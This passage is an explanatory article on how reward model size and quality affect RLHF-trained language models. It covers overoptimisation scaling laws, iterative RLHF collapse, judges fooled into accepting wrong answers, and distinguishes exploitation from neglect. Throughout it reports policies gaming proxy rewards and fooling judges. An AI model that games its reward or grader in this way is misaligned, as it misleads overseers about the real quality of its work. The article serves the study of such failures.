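# Small reward models training larger language models: which skills are lost, and why

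## Reward models, policies and three ways the first can be smaller

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers train it further to do so, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves two models. The *policy* is the language model being trained, considered as a distribution over answers to a prompt. The *reward model* scores answers to prompts, and training changes the policy so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for human raters, who could not read the hundreds of thousands, sometimes millions, of answers that a single run produces.

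The reward model does not have to be the same size as the policy. OpenAI trained a policy with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, and the usual measure of its size) against a reward model with 6 billion. Users generally like a policy better after this kind of training, but it sometimes loses skills, and there are two quite different explanations for that loss.

### The training loop

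In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method that much later work adapts. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers written by contractors to produce the starting policy for their InstructGPT models. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

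To build the reward model they took a language model, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and put in one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Fitting it means finding the weights that best predict the contractors' choices under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

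Here $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The scores are also approximate from the start. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some of them predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the score as a proxy that is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs.

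Then the policy trains. It samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. What PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$D$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the policy before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from where it began. Developers include the penalty because raising the score far enough eventually makes the answers worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the InstructGPT value of 0.02, an answer that has become a thousand times likelier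 than it was at the start costs about 0.14 points, so a modest gain in score can pay for a large shift. Both terms cover only prompts from $D$. For any other kind of prompt this objective contains neither a reward nor a penalty. (The main InstructGPT models had a third term as well, which kept them training on ordinary pretraining text.)

PPO also needs a value function, another network that predicts the expected score, so that the algorithm can tell whether a high score comes from a good answer or an easy prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use this network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$, with score $r_i$, the advantage $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/\mathrm{std}(r)$. Training then makes answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a prompt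 whose answers all score the same provides no training signal. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report on language models, describes runs that used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

A reward model can also steer answers without training the policy. In best-of-n, a developer draws $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert points out that this moves the output a much shorter KL distance than PPO does, which makes sense because the original model produced every answer.

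A scorer can also output text. An *LLM judge*, for example, is a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a judge that rates each answer from one to five. The developers average the five ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to that digit, so an answer with 60% on four and 40% on five scores 4.4. They then pair the best and worst answers to each prompt and use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the policy to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Generative reward models fall between judges and classic reward models, because developers train them on preference data but they produce text. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores each and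 ranks them.

### Fewer parameters, less skill, narrower coverage

People who call a reward model "small" usually mean that it has few parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model grades. *Apertus 1.5* compares a judge of 27 billion parameters with an older one of 235 billion on three benchmarks, each of which tests whether a judge ranks the better answer above worse ones. The newer judge scored 84.0% against 77.5% on the first, 76.5% against 76.1% on the second and 83.3% against 79.3% on the third. The result is less surprising because the older judge activates only about 22 billion parameters per token. But a smaller model can also outscore a larger one among ordinary reward models. In the benchmark table of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averages 75.2 over seven tests, while a 27-billion model from the same series a year earlier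 averages 71.2.

A reward model can be less skilled than its policy even when the two have the same number of parameters. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes reward models built on several 14-billion-parameter language models. One built on Qwen2.5 picked the better answer 93.2% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench. The newer Qwen3 scored 46.4% with its reasoning mode on and 91.7% with it off. The paper tentatively attributes the low score to a mismatch between the preference data and the reasoning mode. Using the 46.4% model to train a 14-billion-parameter policy would have given almost no usable signal, despite the equal parameter counts. The relevant measure in such a case is the *capability gap*, the difference in skill at a given task between policy and reward model, which cannot be determined from parameter counts.

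*Coverage* is the range of tasks and qualities on which the scores carry information. A reward model can be large and accurate on most tasks but still have gaps in coverage. NVIDIA's final reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* had 72 billion parameters, against 8 and 14 billion for the policies, and scored 95.2% on RewardBench. The developers nevertheless removed all mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from the training stage that used it, because they trusted its scores on those prompts less than answer keys and test suites. Earlier, when they had left the mathematics prompts in, accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark fell by 2%. At the other extreme, one experiment in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) trains a one-billion-parameter Llama model against a version of DistilBERT with about 66 million parameters, fitted to film reviews. Such a classifier can be very good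 at telling favourable reviews from hostile ones, but its score does not directly indicate whether a review is true or describes the right film.

### Why developers use small reward models, and how small

The simplest reason to use a small reward model is that it has to score every sampled answer. One pass of preference training for *Apertus 1.5* covered 242,688 prompts. With twelve answers to each, the 8-billion-parameter policy produced about 2.9 million answers in under twelve hours, or at least 67 a second. The developers reserved eight of their 24 nodes for the judge. Their 235-billion-parameter judge needs four nodes per copy, so those eight would have held only two copies, whereas the 27-billion-parameter judge fits on one node.

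Generative reward models use more compute because they write before they score, and comparing answers in pairs adds more. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compared every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 28 comparisons for a group of eight. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reduced the compute in two ways. It retrained its generative reward model with a penalty on long reasoning, which helped to make training substantially faster, and it compared each answer with one fixed answer from another company's model. Neither change affects the parameter count, so pressure to reduce scoring compute can shorten a reward model's reasoning without making the model itself smaller.

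Stability was the other reason in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They had tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could reach a lower validation loss, but training them was less stable. This made them a worse starting point for PPO's value function, and using a reward model and value function of that size would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward models produced equally strong policies. Using the same reward model throughout also made policies of different sizes easier to compare. The concern about the value function doesn't apply to GRPO, which has none, but the concern about compute still applies in full.

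Recent reports that state both sizes differ in how large the reward model is relative to the policy. For *Apertus* (2025), the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, the Swiss developers used one 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series to score alignment data for their 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The reward model scored a fixed set of answers offline, and the policy then trained on those scores. Research experiments often deliberately make the two models the same size. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each policy, from 1 to 3 billion parameters, trains against a reward model of its own size, and a stronger model supplies the *gold reward*, which the experiment treats as the truth. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) starts the policy and reward model from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma network.

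| Work | Policy parameters | Reward model or judge | Policy size ÷ reward model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B | 0.2, 1, 29 |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, film reviews | 1B | about 66M | 15 to 20 |
| *Apertus* | 8B, 70B | 8B | 1, 9 |
| *Apertus 1.5*, online stage | 8B, 70B | 27B judge | 0.3, 2.6 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 1B to 3B | same as policy | 1 |
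| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | 9B | 9B | 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8B, 14B | 72B | 0.1, 0.2 |

Reward models with clearly fewer parameters than their policies are less common than one might expect, and much of the evidence about "weak" reward models comes from pairs of equal size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varies the two sizes separately. When the reward model judged without reasoning first, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reward model reached a gold Elo rating of 1645, against 1513 for a 4-billion policy with an 8-billion reward model. When the reward model reasoned first, the order reversed, with ratings of 1402 and 1488 respectively. The reversal is more surprising, since one would expect the larger policy to start out stronger. Each rating averages a run's five best snapshots, as picked by the gold standard itself, so the results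 don't show which split is better in general. But they make it unlikely that the ratio of sizes alone determines the outcome.

### One loss, explained two ways

Suppose a developer has a model that translates French into English well, trains it for chat with RLHF, and finds that its translations have got worse. Ouyang and colleagues measured a real decline in French-to-English translation. Either of two causes could produce the same drop in the benchmark score.

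In one version, the training prompts include requests for translation. The developer fitted the reward model mostly to English conversation, so its score for a translation depends largely on how smoothly the English reads. Some sampled answers read smoothly but don't translate a difficult clause accurately. These score higher than the faithful ones, so training makes them more common. The score on translation prompts rises throughout training, while a bilingual reader would find more and more errors. This is *exploitation*, in which the policy loses a skill because it shifts toward answers that the reward model overrates. It is usually called reward hacking, but it doesn't require any intention on the policy's part, only errors in the score and enough training for the policy to exploit them.

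In the other version, the training prompts are about recipes, emails and weekend plans, and none of them ask for a translation. The reward model scores the answers quite accurately. But the policy uses the same weights for English chat and translation, and changes that improve the chat make its French translations worse. No score falls as a result, and the KL penalty does not reflect the damage because it is computed on the same prompts as the reward. This is *neglect*, where the policy loses a skill because the reward does not depend on it and so nothing in training protects it. Neglect can also occur when the prompts include translation requests, if the reward model gives good and bad translations the same score.

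One can tell exploitation from neglect by having the reward model score two translations of the same sentence, one from before training and one from after. Under exploitation, it scores the new, worse translation higher. Under neglect, it may score the two equally or even score the old one higher, since it could grade translations well even if it was given none during training. A more accurate reward model would fix the loss from exploitation, but the loss from neglect would remain until someone added translation to the prompts.

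Developers already make roughly this distinction. During RLHF for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses grew rapidly longer, and NVIDIA's team decided that this was not reward hacking because most of the growth was in the model's reasoning, while the reward model scored only the final answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* argues that reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than supervised training because the policy keeps sampling its old behaviours and earning reward for them. It concludes that "old knowledge that remains reward-relevant naturally persists", but the argument does not cover knowledge that earns no reward.

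Some losses will involve both exploitation and neglect. A reward model might overrate long answers to chat prompts, and the policy might exploit this by becoming wordy. The wordiness might then carry over into translations, where it goes uncorrected because nothing scores them.

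## How a smaller reward model changes training

When a language model exploits its reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Testing whether a smaller reward model makes this worse requires varying only the reward model's size and measuring real quality many thousands of times, which would be far too expensive with human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model's scores as the measure of real quality.

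### A large reward model in place of human raters

The gold reward in their experiment came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and Gao and colleagues labelled whichever got the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept back a tenth for testing. On the rest they trained a series of smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. These were the proxies. (Two even smaller ones barely beat chance, and the team left them out.)

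They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in turn and scored the results with the gold model. The policy was 400 times the size of the smallest proxy and less than half the size of the largest. They used best-of-n and PPO, with PPO's KL penalty set to zero. They also shifted the scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, so a positive gold score means an improvement over that policy.

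One of the prompts was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. When it chose among a hundred, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored this sentence 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the sentence's gold score was −0.34. A larger set of answers was more likely to include one that the proxy scored too highly. The trend is not reliable on a single prompt. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy picked a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

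The gold score is a single number covering many kinds of instruction, so a fall in it does not show which skills got worse. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, so the experiment cannot detect errors they share. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out another source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

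Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing among 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. For PPO they had to measure it as training went along. The curves that fitted best were

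$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the gold score and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formulas come from curve fitting and not from a theory, but the one for best-of-n passed a fair test. The team chose it on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training.

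Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's parameter count, approximately logarithmically. In PPO, $\alpha$ changed so little that one value was enough for every size, and $\beta$ accounted for the whole effect of size. With both methods, $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew.

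The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest score, but that is the position of the peak.) For PPO,

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

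An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a higher $\beta$. Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha = 0.6$ with either of two reward models, and $\beta$ is 0.1 for the larger and 0.15 for the smaller. With the larger model, the gold score peaks at 0.9 when $d = 3$, which takes about 22,000 answers. With the smaller one, it peaks at 0.6 when $d = 2$, which takes about 147. A developer who drew 22,000 answers with the smaller model would get a gold score of $3 \times (0.6 - 0.45) = 0.45$, half of what the larger model would have given. The developer couldn't see this drop in the smaller model's own scores, because the best score in a sample never falls as the sample grows.

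PPO can be more sensitive than best-of-n to a rise in $\beta$, because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential in the formula for the peak's location. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.6 and $\beta$ rises by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, the peak moves from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 2.7$ and its height falls from 1.48 to 0.82. The KL divergence at the peak drops from about 55 to about 7. In the best-of-n example, the same proportional rise in $\beta$ lowered it from 9 to 4.

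The KL figures for the two methods are not directly comparable. PPO needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

They also tried restoring the KL penalty in runs where the policy and reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run sooner would have, but it did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

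### Why random error is not enough

An obvious guess is that small reward models are simply noisier. Noise does have a cost, and Gao and colleagues work it out under the name of regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Let $X$ be an answer's gold score, and let the proxy's score be $\hat X = X + Z$, where $Z$ is random error that has nothing to do with $X$. Picking answers with a high $\hat X$ partly picks good answers and partly picks lucky errors. If $X$ and $Z$ both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

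$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the slope of a regression of $X$ on $\hat X$, which is their covariance divided by the variance of $\hat X$. The covariance equals $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ because the error is independent of $X$. If the error has a third of the variance of real quality, three quarters of each extra point of proxy score is real on average, and this falls to half if the variances are equal.

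The fraction stays above zero however large the error becomes, so a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, but by a smaller amount. With this kind of error, the gold curve would climb slowly and never turn down. The formula also holds approximately when the error is tightly bounded instead of normal. Since the measured curves do turn down, either the errors break the formula's assumptions or something besides noise is involved.

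Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that, as the policy moves, its answers become unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the link between proxy and gold score weakens on such answers. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments, apparently for this reason. They connect the shortfall in $\alpha$ with noise, and $\beta$ with this failure on unfamiliar answers.

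On that reading, the PPO results suggest that a small reward model improved the policy about as well as a large one early in training, but stopped being useful sooner. At $d = 1$ the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the gold score equals $\alpha$, which was about the same for every reward model size.

### A larger policy, and more data

In a brief test by Gao and colleagues, exploitation did not seem to depend on how much larger the policy was than the reward model. They trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which they treat as a measure of exploitation, was also almost the same. They saw similar results with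 a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimise substantially faster than the smaller one, but it did not. One possible explanation they offer is that a larger starting policy only models the human-written answers it trained on more accurately, which gives it no extra ability to exploit the reward model. The result counts against the view that the size ratio between policy and reward model drives exploitation, but the evidence is not strong, because it covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues also did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

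The amount of preference data mattered as well as the size of the reward model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. With more, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger ones did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal results and may be an accident of their setup. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped a good deal. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss. If so, adding parameters helps mainly because it is one way to make the reward model more accurate.

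### When the reward model keeps retraining

Each proxy in that experiment stayed fixed while the policy changed. In practice, developers often retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, hoping to correct its errors on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can fail when the reward model is too small.

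In their demonstration, the policy is not a language model but a point in a ten-dimensional space with a little random noise around it. The true quality of a point is its height on a single hill, which peaks at 10 and falls towards zero on all sides. The reward model is a neural network with two hidden layers, which have 32 units each in one version (about 1,400 weights in all) and 256 units each in the other (about 69,000). Training runs for 4,000 rounds. In each round, the policy takes 15 steps towards higher scores from the reward model, which then retrains on the 50 most recent samples, five of them new.

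Over five repetitions, the policy that trained against the small network stayed far from the top of the hill. This failure mostly disappeared with the large network. Gauthier and colleagues describe a chase in which the policy moves to a region that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects the error there, the policy is moving to another region where the reward model has little data. The small network presumably does worse because it cannot fit the whole hill at once, so correcting it in one place spoils the fit elsewhere.

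The amount of stored data also mattered. Raising the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help the small network, but when it kept every sample from the start of training, the policy came close to the top. So a reward model with 1,400 weights could work for this problem, but not if it also discarded its old data.

The small reward network had too little capacity for the quality it had to represent, even though it was more than a hundred times larger than the ten-number policy that exploited it. Gauthier and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with 1 billion parameters against a DeBERTa reward model with about 184 million. They did not vary the reward model's size in that experiment, so the capacity result comes only from the toy problem.

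### Judges that cannot learn to judge

Recent work with language models has moved from scalar reward models to judges that reason before they give a score. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 mathematics problems without showing the reward model any correct answers. They compared prompted judges with judges they had trained for the task. To train a judge, they sampled 16 answers to each problem from the policy, had a 120-billion-parameter model mark each answer right or wrong, and rewarded the judge when its score matched the mark. The table gives the policy's average score over five mathematics competitions after training against each reward model.

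| Reward model | Parameters | Policy's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Athene, scalar | 8B | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 judge, prompted | 8B | 35.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 8B | 36.0 |
| AceMath, scalar | 7B | 36.1 |
| Qwen3 judge, trained | 1.7B | 37.8 |
| Qwen3 judge, prompted | 1.7B | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS judge, prompted | 120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 judge, prompted | 32B | 41.9 |
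| Qwen3 judge, trained | 32B | 43.4 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter judge raised the accuracy of its marks by ten percentage points and led to a better policy. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter judge barely changed its accuracy, and the policy did about a point worse than with the prompted version, a difference too small to read much into. To mark a hard competition problem without an answer key, a judge has to do something close to solving it, and a judge that can't do this may gain little from training.

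Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the policy, but their own table supports a weaker version of this claim. The prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge was the same model as the policy, and it still raised the policy's average by 3.6 points. It also beat four reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one of which made the policy clearly worse at mathematics. Increasing the judge from 32 billion to 120 billion parameters brought no further gain. The benefit of training the large judge depended on which model's answers it was trained on. When the team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama or Qwen3 model, the policy reached only 41.1 and 40.4 respectively, slightly below the result with the prompted judge.

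Another experiment in the same paper uses a verifier that is actually smaller than its policy. The policy has 4 billion parameters, and the verifier, which only decides whether the policy's final answer matches a reference answer, has 1.5 billion. On a training set where most answers are short numbers, the policy's average over eight tests rose from 13.3 to 29.9, nearly as high as the 30.5 it reached with a 120-billion-parameter verifier. On a training set where the answers are equations, matrices and other objects that can be written in many equivalent ways, the average fell to 9.5 with the small verifier but rose to 31.8 with the large one. Training with the small verifier on this second set also lowered the policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition with numerical answers, from 12.5% to 0.4%.

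Both cases used the same policy and verifier but different training problems, which changed how hard the answers were to check. The gap between the two models' abilities at the task therefore explains the contrast much better than their parameter counts do. It is less clear that the collapse was exploitation, because a verifier can also ruin training by rejecting good answers, even if it never overrates bad ones. On 168 deliberately difficult cases, the small verifier agreed with human labels 83% of the time, compared with 95% for the large one, and its mistakes were mainly failures to recognise correct answers.

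### When a small reward model is enough

Results in programming are more encouraging. In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters that score programs without running them. They trained these models on programs that an 8-billion-parameter policy had written during an earlier reinforcement learning run, pairing programs that passed every test with ones that failed. They also added pairs in which the rejected program solves a different problem, so that the policy could not earn a high score with good code that ignores the question.

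They then used each reward model to train a fresh copy of the 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average score on four programming benchmarks rose from 25.0 to 35.4 with the smallest reward model, 37.2 with the middle one and 38.6 with the largest. Training on actual test results gave 37.0. Larger reward models produced larger gains, but the smallest still produced about three quarters of the gain from the largest, which is nearly five times its size.

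It also did much better than a general-purpose Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, which brought the policy only to 29.3. Part of that difference came from a safeguard in the training setup, which gave zero reward to any response whose code could not be extracted or did not parse. When Zhu and colleagues added the same safeguard to the Skywork runs, the average rose to about 32.0, still well below the small specialist's 35.4. The order reversed in a best-of-n test, where the reward models chose among eight programs by a different, 7-billion-parameter policy. There the specialist scored 38.2 and the Skywork model 41.2. One possible reason is that the specialist had learned from the 8-billion-parameter policy's mistakes, which would fit what Aggarwal and colleagues found about whose answers a judge is trained on.

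Zhu and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter policy, apparently with the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its score rose from 31.8 to 43.4, compared with 39.1 when it trained on test results. This advantage over training on test results was bigger than the 8-billion-parameter policy's, so using a larger policy did no visible harm. They also found no downturn of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. When they extended a run with the 8-billion-parameter policy from 250 to 650 steps, the reward and the share of correct programs both kept rising. However, the reward model did have exploitable errors. Among the programs it ranked first in their group, the incorrect ones were 28% longer than the correct ones.

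A small judge can also do well if it is given the correct answers, since working them out is the difficult part of grading. When Aggarwal and colleagues first compared mathematics judges, without supplying the answers, replacing the prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge with the 32-billion-parameter one improved the policy by 3.0 points. The improvement fell to 0.5 points when they repeated the comparison with the answers supplied.

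Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, report something similar for questions with no single correct answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with a 235-billion-parameter judge, which marked each answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. They put as much of the relevant knowledge as possible into the criteria. Judging whether an answer "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes takes knowledge of the science, whereas checking whether it mentions hydrogen bonding only takes reading the answer. Four judges agreed more closely with a reference judge on criteria that only required reading than on those that required knowledge. The average Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) was 0.72 against 0.61, although only 59 criteria required knowledge.

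When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 235-billion-parameter judge with one of 32 billion, the quality of the trained policy stayed essentially the same. The smaller judge was still as large as the policy, so this was not a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one. It also graded with criteria that the 235-billion-parameter model had written before training began, by comparing the policy's answers with those of stronger models.

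## Whether the gap between policy and reward model matters, or only the reward model's quality

Replacing a large reward model with a small one usually makes the scores less accurate and also makes the reward model less capable relative to the policy. Either change could explain why exploitation gets worse.

Under the *gap account*, exploitation gets worse as the policy outgrows the reward model, so a reward model that works well today will stop working once the policy improves enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) says the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) builds a model of oversight on the same idea. Under the *judge account*, the reward model's own accuracy determines how fast and how deeply a policy exploits it, and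 the policy's ability matters little. An accurate reward model could then go on training policies that are more capable than it is.

The effect of the gap between policy and reward model is hard to separate from the effect of the reward model's quality. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's answers grew longer, and its score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard depended heavily on whether the benchmark corrected for style. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable. The larger reward model was probably the better grader, but it was also further ahead of the policy, so either difference could explain the result.

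Enlarging the policy while keeping the reward model fixed can change both the gap and the reward model's accuracy on the answers it grades, because a stronger policy's mistakes may be harder to spot. Separating the two effects requires a crossed design, which trains several policies against several reward models and compares pairings with similar gaps but different reward models. Suppose a weak policy with a mediocre reward model has the same gap as a stronger policy with a good one. If the gap determines exploitation, both pairings should show about the same amount, but if the reward model's quality does, the pairing with the mediocre reward model should show more.

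### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran an experiment of this kind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems after brief fine-tuning. The experiment paired these policies with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. There were twelve pairings, or cells, with two to four training runs in each.

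The judge was given a problem and a proposed solution, without the answer key, and prompted to answer whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's reply. The policies were trained with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty.

Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1. To track exploitation, Wang gave each cell a pass mark that 80% of the policy's correct answers reached at the start, and kept it there. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. If $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the rate at the start, the *fooled fraction* is

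$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

$h$ is 0 when wrong answers pass no more often than at the start, and 1 when all of them pass. With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 26.5% of wrong answers passed at first and about 86% late in training, so $h$ was about $(0.86 - 0.265)/0.735 = 0.81$. *Onset* is the first step at which $h$ reaches a threshold and stays above it for two consecutive five-step windows. The table gives onset for the threshold of 0.3. *Plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

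| Judge | Policy | Judge AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
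| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 46.5% |

Plateaus were generally lower with more accurate judges. Across the twelve cells, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between plateau and the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, although for OLMo the interval for the difference just touched zero.

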